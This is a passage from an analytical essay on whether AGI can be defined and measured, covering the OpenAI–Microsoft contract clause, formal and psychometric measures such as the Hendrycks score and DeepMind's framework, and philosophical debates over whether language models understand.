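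In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a machine outperforms people at their jobs depends on laws and organisations as well as on the machine. If society doesn't let AI systems run large medical experiments on people, no AI system can do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. They therefore consider it a "category error" to look for this kind of AGI by testing a system in a laboratory.

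The charter's definition was also too loose for a contract. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, and OpenAI alone could originally decide when that was, according to Fortune (2025). The Information later reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial threshold. Under that agreement, according to Simon Willison's history of the clause, AGI would mean systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion.

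That threshold is an operational definition that accountants could apply, but it has almost no construct validity. A company might make $100 billion from a narrow advertising product, and a machine as able as any scientist would miss the threshold if its owner gave it away.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel had verified AGI. Six months later the companies amended the deal again. Microsoft (2026) said that the payments would now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the "until AGI" clause was gone.

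Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried using a sum of money, then a committee, to determine whether AGI had been reached, and then agreed to a contract that didn't need the term. This is what we would expect if nobody could define AGI precisely enough to enforce. But the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. The same amendment capped OpenAI's payments and let it sell its products through any cloud provider, and a fixed end date is easier to plan around than a scientific discovery.

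By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were describing AGI in very different ways. Days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. On 3 September, Brockman told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says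 as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

OpenAI could have compared Astra with the 2018 definition of AGI, which is still in its charter. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials reported near-perfect scores on tests of mathematics, puzzles and hacking but left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval was the closest thing OpenAI had to a test of its own definition, though a high score would not have shown that Astra met it, because the test consists of single tasks and a job involves more than that.

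No test result could contradict Brockman's statement that a feeling is "not unreasonable", so it is a clear case of an irrefutable claim. But he made it at a press briefing, and the six traps are supposed to be about research. OpenAI's researchers could still measure their progress on exact targets, such as lower perplexity. Because the company's final goal was vague, though, the public could not check whether they had reached it.

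### Would reaching AGI change anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would not be a useful milestone even if people agreed on a definition. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which they consider a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and the weapon had immediate consequences. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately consequential.

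They sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on effects, like the one in OpenAI's charter, can't be applied until AI has spread through the economy, which may take decades. A second kind requires humanlike understanding or reasoning inside the machine, which is hard to observe. The third kind, which covers most definitions, relies on behaviour in tests and encourages developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful elsewhere. Their hypothetical example is a more competent successor to OpenAI's o3 model that can find and run any software on the internet. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat every human. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI in this way and still fail badly at many real jobs.

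They also argue that declaring AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, because firms had to reorganise and workers had to learn new skills. On danger, they distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to change in the world (power). They see no level of capability at which humans must lose control, because people can decide how much power to give a system however capable it is.

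Declaring AGI can have consequences when people agree to attach them. Under the October 2025 terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a verified declaration would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement. Brockman's announcement had no effect on the contract because the companies had removed that clause in April.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 example that no useful AI agent for booking travel had yet appeared is now dated, since OpenAI's launch video for Astra showed it booking a tennis court while it worked on other tasks. This doesn't affect their argument about slow adoption. The bigger uncertainty is whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it but admit they could be wrong, and they want early-warning systems for it. They also say that meeting a definition of AGI wouldn't show whether this danger had arrived, because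 either AGI or unlimited self-improvement could come without the other.

If AGI has no exact threshold, governments and businesses should not plan around the day it arrives. Researchers might still aim at it. Fluency in a foreign language has no exact threshold either, and people make progress by trying to become fluent.

### In defence of vague goals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state highly specific goals, that the field pursue many goals and spread its computing power among them, and that users, other disciplines and affected communities help choose the goals. They respond to the view that AGI would be a good goal if researchers defined it better, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. They accept that such work may avoid some of the traps, but object that people often like AGI as a goal because it promises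 to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word would feed hype however carefully anyone defined it.

They suggest that if the field insists on a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree even more about what it requires. They reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs, and democratic ways to settle what those needs are. But if good methods can make a vague goal acceptable, supporters of AGI can make the same argument.

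The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, made that defence in *What is Intelligence?* (2013), arguing that exact definitions usually come late in a field's development. Mathematicians used numbers for thousands of years before set theory let them define "number" properly in the twentieth century. Engineers had talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s without agreeing on what would count. In 1995 a car drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. Engineers could see that this was an advance, whether or not the car counted as self-driving, because they had precise measures such as accident rates and the share of a trip that a car completed unaided.

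The comparison with self-driving cars is helpful but imperfect. Everyone knew that a finished self-driving car would take a passenger anywhere a human driver could. People disagree about what would count as AGI, since some want a machine that can do most jobs and others want one that learns new skills as efficiently as a person.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) also shows how precise targets can mislead. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of a machine of superhuman intelligence. Chess strength was easy to measure, and machines surpassed the best players without becoming general. Researchers who had replaced "general intelligence" with "grandmaster chess" would have had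 a specific goal but been wrong about what reaching it meant. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would presumably answer that chess was a fine goal as long as researchers did not describe it as intelligence.

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared pursuing AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A vague destination can still set a direction. Someone leaving New York should drive west, and doesn't yet need to know where the Bay Area's boundary lies.

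These defences answer part of the charge of bad science, because researchers don't have to define AGI before they start as long as they test each step precisely. The defences also excuse some Generality Debt, because it is reasonable to put off decisions about a machine that doesn't exist yet. But they don't remove the Illusion of Consensus, since researchers can work in the same rough direction for a long time before discovering that they mean different things by AGI. They also don't address Presuming Value-Neutrality, the Goal Lottery or Normalized Exclusion, which concern who chose the goal and whether it was worth pursuing. And a rough direction isn't enough to determine whether AGI has been achieved, so claims like Brockman's remain impossible to refute.

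Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that the term had outlived its usefulness for a similar reason. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI systems could only filter spam or read zip codes, the cloud was far away, and the term gave people a rough direction. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others, so the term no longer indicates a direction. She would replace it with whichever milestone the speaker has in mind, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Full automation of AI research would be easier to check than adaptability, because a company can find out whether it still needs its human researchers, whereas someone would have to design a test of adaptability.

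## Attempts to turn AGI into a measurement

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, has since worked on three proposals for measuring it: a formula he and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, a scale of levels from 2023 and a programme of psychological tests from 2026. A separate group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed a fourth in 2025, a score on which 100% means AGI. Together, the four proposals make the best available case that AGI is measurable.

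### A formula covering every environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Pinker started from almost the same definition and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Legg and Hutter instead add up the results from all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

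The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment μ returns an observation and a reward after each action, as a video game returns a picture and a score. E contains every environment a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that no agent can collect more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so a 5-bit environment has a weight of 1/32 and a 10-bit environment 1/1,024. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

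The formula gives simpler environments more weight, which favours learners that expect patterns to continue. This avoids the no-free-lunch result that all learners perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. Nothing in the formula is specific to humans, so in principle it applies to an ant as well as to a language model.

Nobody can calculate Υ. To find K(μ), we would need a program that simulates the environment μ and a proof that no shorter program does the same. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop. We can often find a short program for an environment without knowing whether it is the shortest.

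The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose environment A needs 5 bits on one machine and B needs 10. An agent that earns full reward in A and nothing in B scores 1/32 on the pair, and an agent with the opposite strengths scores 1/1,024. On another machine the two lengths could be reversed, and the second agent would score higher. Any such machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, which limits how much an environment's program length can differ between them. But a difference of 100 bits changes the environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

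Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, there is a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score. They choose a machine that gives a very short program to an environment where any departure from that agent's behaviour ends all reward forever.

Other researchers have tried to make the idea practical by sampling environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, for example, scores agents on automatically generated interactive environments and allows for differences in their speed. Someone still has to choose the generator, and that choice has the same effect as choosing the reference machine.

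If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, it scores higher on every reference machine. When each agent does better than the other in some environments, their ranking can depend on which reference machine is used.

### Performance crossed with generality

*Levels of AGI*, which Legg wrote with Morris and colleagues in 2023, compares AI systems with people. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each label can apply to a narrow system or a general one. The paper classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow,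 and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

This scheme removes some confusion, because people who disagree about whether a model "is AGI" may agree about its breadth and differ only over how good it has to be. Musser illustrates the same distinction with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and early language models, which were general but barely articulate.

To assign a system a level, we need to know which tasks count. A general system has to reach a given level on most of a wide range of tasks, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls that wording vague. A model at the 95th percentile on 60% of the tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest would be an expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but would not even be competent if it means nearly all. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that Morris and colleagues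 described the requirements for a future set of benchmarks but did not supply one that anybody could run.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did supply a list in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The 33 co-authors include people with very different views of language models, among them Marcus, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and former Google head Eric Schmidt.

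Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses of people's test scores. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones such as spatial scanning at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out the physical abilities and grouped the rest into ten categories worth ten points each.

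| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
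| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's ten points are split among several narrower abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules are worth one each. GPT-5 earned every point except two for induction and the one for adaptation. For retrieval, it earned four points, all for fluency, and none of the four available for avoiding invented facts. Testers can check for invented facts by asking about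 an event that never happened, such as how Napoleon won his South African campaign.

The version of GPT-4 tested could not process images or sound, so it could earn no points for visual or auditory processing. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from processing images and sound, and the other eighteen came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge.

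The definition describes tasks and gives example questions. Solving the examples is not enough to earn the points, and graders can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on one published dataset. But it leaves room for judgment, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to make their own estimates of a model's score.

When Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition in October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. We can't check that prediction against their own figures, because the project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The measure was meant to track progress, but it has no official score for GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman to welcome people to the AGI era. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 scores in November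 2026.

### What a total can hide

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81, which sounds close to human level even though the model would remember nothing from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues raise a similar case and compare it to amnesia. They recommend publishing a model's score on each ability along with the total.

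The geometric mean, by contrast, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0. This fits the idea that a general system needs every ability, just as a car needs both an engine and wheels.

However, the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If the model's memory score rises from 0 to 1, its geometric mean rises from 0 to 57, while its arithmetic mean rises only from 81 to 81.1. Raising the memory score to 10 brings the geometric mean to 72. A model could therefore appear to go more than halfway to AGI because a grader gave it one point for weak recall.

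Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in the family of generalised means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores, and p sets how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

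On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. (Fourati gives GPT-5's original total as 58, but the published figure is 57.) GPT-5 still scores well above GPT-4, but it looks much further from human level.

Fourati cites two hard reasoning tests in support of the lower figures. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This support is weak because there is no reason to expect a percentage on one set of puzzles to equal a percentage of human intelligence, and a formula that produces low numbers will tend to roughly match the scores on any test where models do badly.

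The zeros cause another problem. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31, and a billionth about 8. In the example with nine scores of 90, a millionth would give 23 instead of 0. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement to use, but the choice affects Fourati's final score.

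The result also depends on how we divide the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a list of 16 abilities that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one. If we merge them in the same way, GPT-5 has a combined memory score of 20 out of 100 and no zeros. Its geometric mean is then about 54, although its answers haven't changed. The arithmetic mean rises much less, from 57 to 61.

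Dividing abilities more finely can instead lower the score. When Fourati applied the weighted geometric mean to the components of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score for that ability fell from 70 to 19 because the model scored zero on adaptation.

The weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weightings would be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted twice, and 50% if the three kinds of memory counted twice instead.

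But GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of positive weights, and none of the means that Fourati considers, can put GPT-4 ahead. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, the arbitrary choices affect the size of the difference, but they can reverse a ranking only when each system is better at something. We can therefore say that GPT-5 was an advance toward this target without accepting that it was 57% of the way there.

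### A profile compared with real adults

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, lists ten abilities without combining them. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

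Testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers had never seen. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who had all finished secondary school but were otherwise representative of the population. For each faculty, they would report the share of the sample that the system outperformed. A system that did better than 620 of 1,000 adults on memory would be at the 62nd percentile for memory.

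This is more informative than a score out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a "well-educated adult", meaning someone highly proficient in every area they test, whether or not that person went to university, but they have not measured a sample of such people. Burnell and colleagues would measure what actual adults can do and report the uncertainty around each estimate.

They write that a system below the median on one faculty would have a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample on everything.

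Most adults would fall short of the middle standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans on any faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means falling below the median, most people would lack that generality too. A fairer test of ordinary human generality would compare the machine's whole profile with those of individual adults, including how low their weakest scores usually are.

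The framework also differs from the Hendrycks score in what it counts as intelligence. The Hendrycks score gives up to ten points for speed, while Burnell and colleagues report speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They say they judge what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does so, but they also write that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning. That is a condition on how the system works, and it raises the critics' main question about language models again, which test scores alone may not be enough to answer.

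So far this is a plan for measuring AGI, and the profiles Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests, and in March 2026 they announced a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to help fill them. According to @IT's *AGIはどうすれば実現するのか？* (2026), entrants could design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, which are five of the framework's ten faculties.

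### Do human tests work on machines?

Psychologists know what many of these tests reveal about people. A person who repeats nine digits backwards has to hold them in mind, so a good score suggests that they will also do well at mental arithmetic. A language model has the digits in its input while it answers, so it may get the same score for a different reason, and the score may not predict the same things.

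A test that compares groups needs *measurement invariance*, which means that its questions measure the same quality in each group. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence of this. It cites a case in which researchers ranked models by their scores on psychological instruments designed for people, then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This shows that validating a test on people isn't enough to validate it for models. It doesn't show that tests of memory or reasoning fail in the same way, because sexism and racism are attitudes.

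How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A score that only describes what a model can do, such as recall last week's grocery list, can be accurate even if the model does not resemble a person. But people usually want the score to predict how the model will do at work that nobody has tested. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* calls for checking such predictions on new cases of the work they cover. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

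Tools make the comparison harder still. Hendrycks and colleagues describe some uses of tools as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A developer can compensate for missing long-term memory by putting weeks of notes into the model's input, or for unreliable recall by connecting a search engine. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and eventually fail as experience accumulates, and that looking up facts is no substitute for learning from experience.

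Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with its tools, so an agent that saved an address to a file on Monday and read it back on Friday could get credit for memory. But they note that tools can interfere with a test meant to isolate one faculty. If a system searches the internet to answer questions about historical events, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They recommend deciding case by case whether to allow tools, and giving human participants the same ones.

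A model's score can change substantially with the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so anyone who bases a claim about AGI on them has to specify which one they are using.

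### How well each kind of definition settles a dispute

Aguilera Briones compares these approaches with others by asking whether each definition could settle a public dispute over whether AGI has arrived. He rates one example of each of five kinds of definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills.

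| Kind of definition | Has a clear test | Requires breadth | States whether autonomy matters | Specifies the comparison | Stays stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Can replace people at paid work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks score | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
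| Skill-acquisition efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then examines the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The evidence he uses from 2024 and 2025 could support that claim only under the loosest kind of definition, beating people at cognitive tasks. Under that definition, supporters of the claim can choose the tasks after seeing what the systems do well. The Hendrycks definition also uses a well-educated adult for comparison, but it sets a much higher standard because a model has to match that adult across all ten abilities.

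These marks are one person's judgments, and Aguilera Briones says other people need to apply the criteria independently before anyone treats them as validated. The "high" mark for the Hendrycks score's test seems generous, because graders choose their own questions and may reach different totals. Aguilera Briones also asks who writes a definition, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it. Google DeepMind wrote two of the frameworks in this section and builds systems that those frameworks would assess. This is a good reason for the independent audits that Burnell and colleagues recommend, though it doesn't make the frameworks wrong.

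Legg and Hutter's formula defines general intelligence precisely, contrary to the complaint that nobody can, but its precision makes it unusable as a test. Under the Hendrycks definition, evidence can count against a claim of AGI, which critics have said is impossible. GPT-5 did not meet the definition, and anyone could confirm this by asking the model to recall something from the day before. The definition's ten abilities also let us recognise progress in the clear cases, where one system is at least as good as another at all of them.

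A profile also avoids part of Pinker and Gopnik's objection. Even if general intelligence is only a name for a collection of separate abilities, testers can still measure each one. They can also record the trade-offs Gopnik expects, because the profile would show a gain in one ability alongside a loss in another.

None of the four instruments can establish the day AGI arrives or exactly how far away it is, because the answer depends on how scores are weighted, how zeros are treated, which adults are used for comparison and which tools testers allow. A committee could agree on those choices, as a licensing authority does for a driving test, and produce a usable pass mark. Researchers would still have to find out whether machines that passed could do the other things we expect of people who pass.

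## The argument that impressive output does not show understanding

Many critics think a machine could pass every test in the previous section without understanding anything. Researchers are divided on whether a language model could ever understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, reported in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense" if given enough data and computing power.

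Part of the disagreement is about the word "understand", which has at least three senses here. Someone with *reliable use* of the concept of boiling answers questions about it correctly, including unfamiliar ones such as why pasta takes longer to cook on a mountain. Someone with an *internal model* reaches those answers by representing how heat, air pressure and boiling point affect one another. *Conscious grasp* is the experience of seeing why the pasta takes longer. We can test for reliable use by asking enough varied questions. To establish that a language model has an internal model, researchers also need to study what happens inside the network. There is no agreed test for conscious grasp in a machine. Mitchell and Krakauer give the sceptics' example that a language model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle.

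### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning just by predicting text. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and what the speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Pre-training data contains a vast number of expressions but no intents, so they argue that a model can't learn from it which intents go with which expressions.

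Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it gradually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus can't help because it can't connect the words to things.

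They tried the bear question on GPT-2, and one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That claim was wrong. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, could already cite a model that solved complex quantitative problems after being trained only to predict text.

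Bender and Koller could reply that correct answers don't prove understanding. They make this argument about translation. If a model that had never seen paired translations learned to translate as well as one that had, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This is consistent with their definition, but it makes the octopus's failure with the bear irrelevant. If a model could succeed at everything and still not understand, its lack of understanding can't help us predict which abilities it will acquire.

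Bender and Koller's argument also covers only systems trained on text prediction alone. They accept that a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from programs accompanied by tests that specify the right outputs. In another of their examples, a model sees all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does, and then has to execute one. Developers now supply much of what that model lacked, because they run the code that models write and use the results to train them. So even if Bender and Koller are right about pre-training, their argument doesn't show that current models haven't learned meaning.

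In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two co-authors gave this view its popular name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was mainly a warning about the costs and risks of ever larger models, but people remember it for its image of a language model as a parrot that strings words together by probability and means nothing by them. Piantadosi and Hill object that a language model, unlike a parrot, has rich internal states that cause what it writes, and they think these probably involve some implicit planning.

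Piantadosi and Hill mainly object that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. "Perpetual motion machine" means something to us although no such machine could exist. We would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, without having seen anything like it. They are stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. Philosophers call these relations a concept's *conceptual role*. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model might recover the relations between concepts from text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

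If the octopus has learned from messages that coconuts are hard, heavy and roughly the size of a head, it could give useful advice about the catapult even if it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. Text could support an internal model of much of the world in this way, with some gaps. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts and that language models lack parts of human meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should determine how much a particular model has learned by studying what models represent, rather than by thought experiment alone.

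Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but deny that a speaker needs any contact with the thing referred to. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article, which is all he knows about Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A language model learns the name from that community's writing, so its words might refer in the same way.

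Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a language model's words refer. A model might not belong to the linguistic community, for example because it doesn't intend to use words as the community does. Even if its words refer, this shows little about understanding. Luke refers to Peano although his only substantial belief about him is wrong. So Mandelkern and Linzen's reply answers the charge that a model's output is meaningless marks, but it doesn't show that the model has reliable use, an internal model or conscious grasp.

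### Can the right answers come from the wrong process?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the answers are so good that they think there is a Chinese speaker inside. But the person is only following rules about the shapes of symbols and never learns what they mean. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle concluded that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't produce real understanding.

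The best-known objection is the Systems Reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as a charge that Searle looks for understanding in the wrong place. The person is only one part of the system, as a processor is only one part of a computer, and the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the instructions, do everything in their head and still not understand a word. But this only moves the system into the person's head and doesn't show that the system lacks understanding.

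Searle's example is persuasive because we imagine being in the room and noticing that we can't follow the conversation, so it mainly concerns conscious understanding. Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so no test of those answers could count for or against his conclusion. If he is right, a language model might meet a definition of AGI based on what machines can do, such as Gubrud's, without ever understanding in Searle's sense.

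Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are always sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

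Nobody could build this machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) considers a much smaller table, with a reply for every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. That table would need 10,000^100 = 10^400 entries, and the observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. Block himself counts only meaningful sentences and still roughly estimates 10^1500 possibilities for an hour's conversation. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything.

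The reply works against that definition, but the size of the table limits what the example can show about real systems. A model with a trillion parameters can't store anything like 10^400 replies. If it responds sensibly to a wide range of new conversations, it has to work out most of its responses from something far more compact than a list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which can't supply the answer to 13 × 12. A system that reliably answers such questions must be using some kind of rule, though it might be a shallow one.

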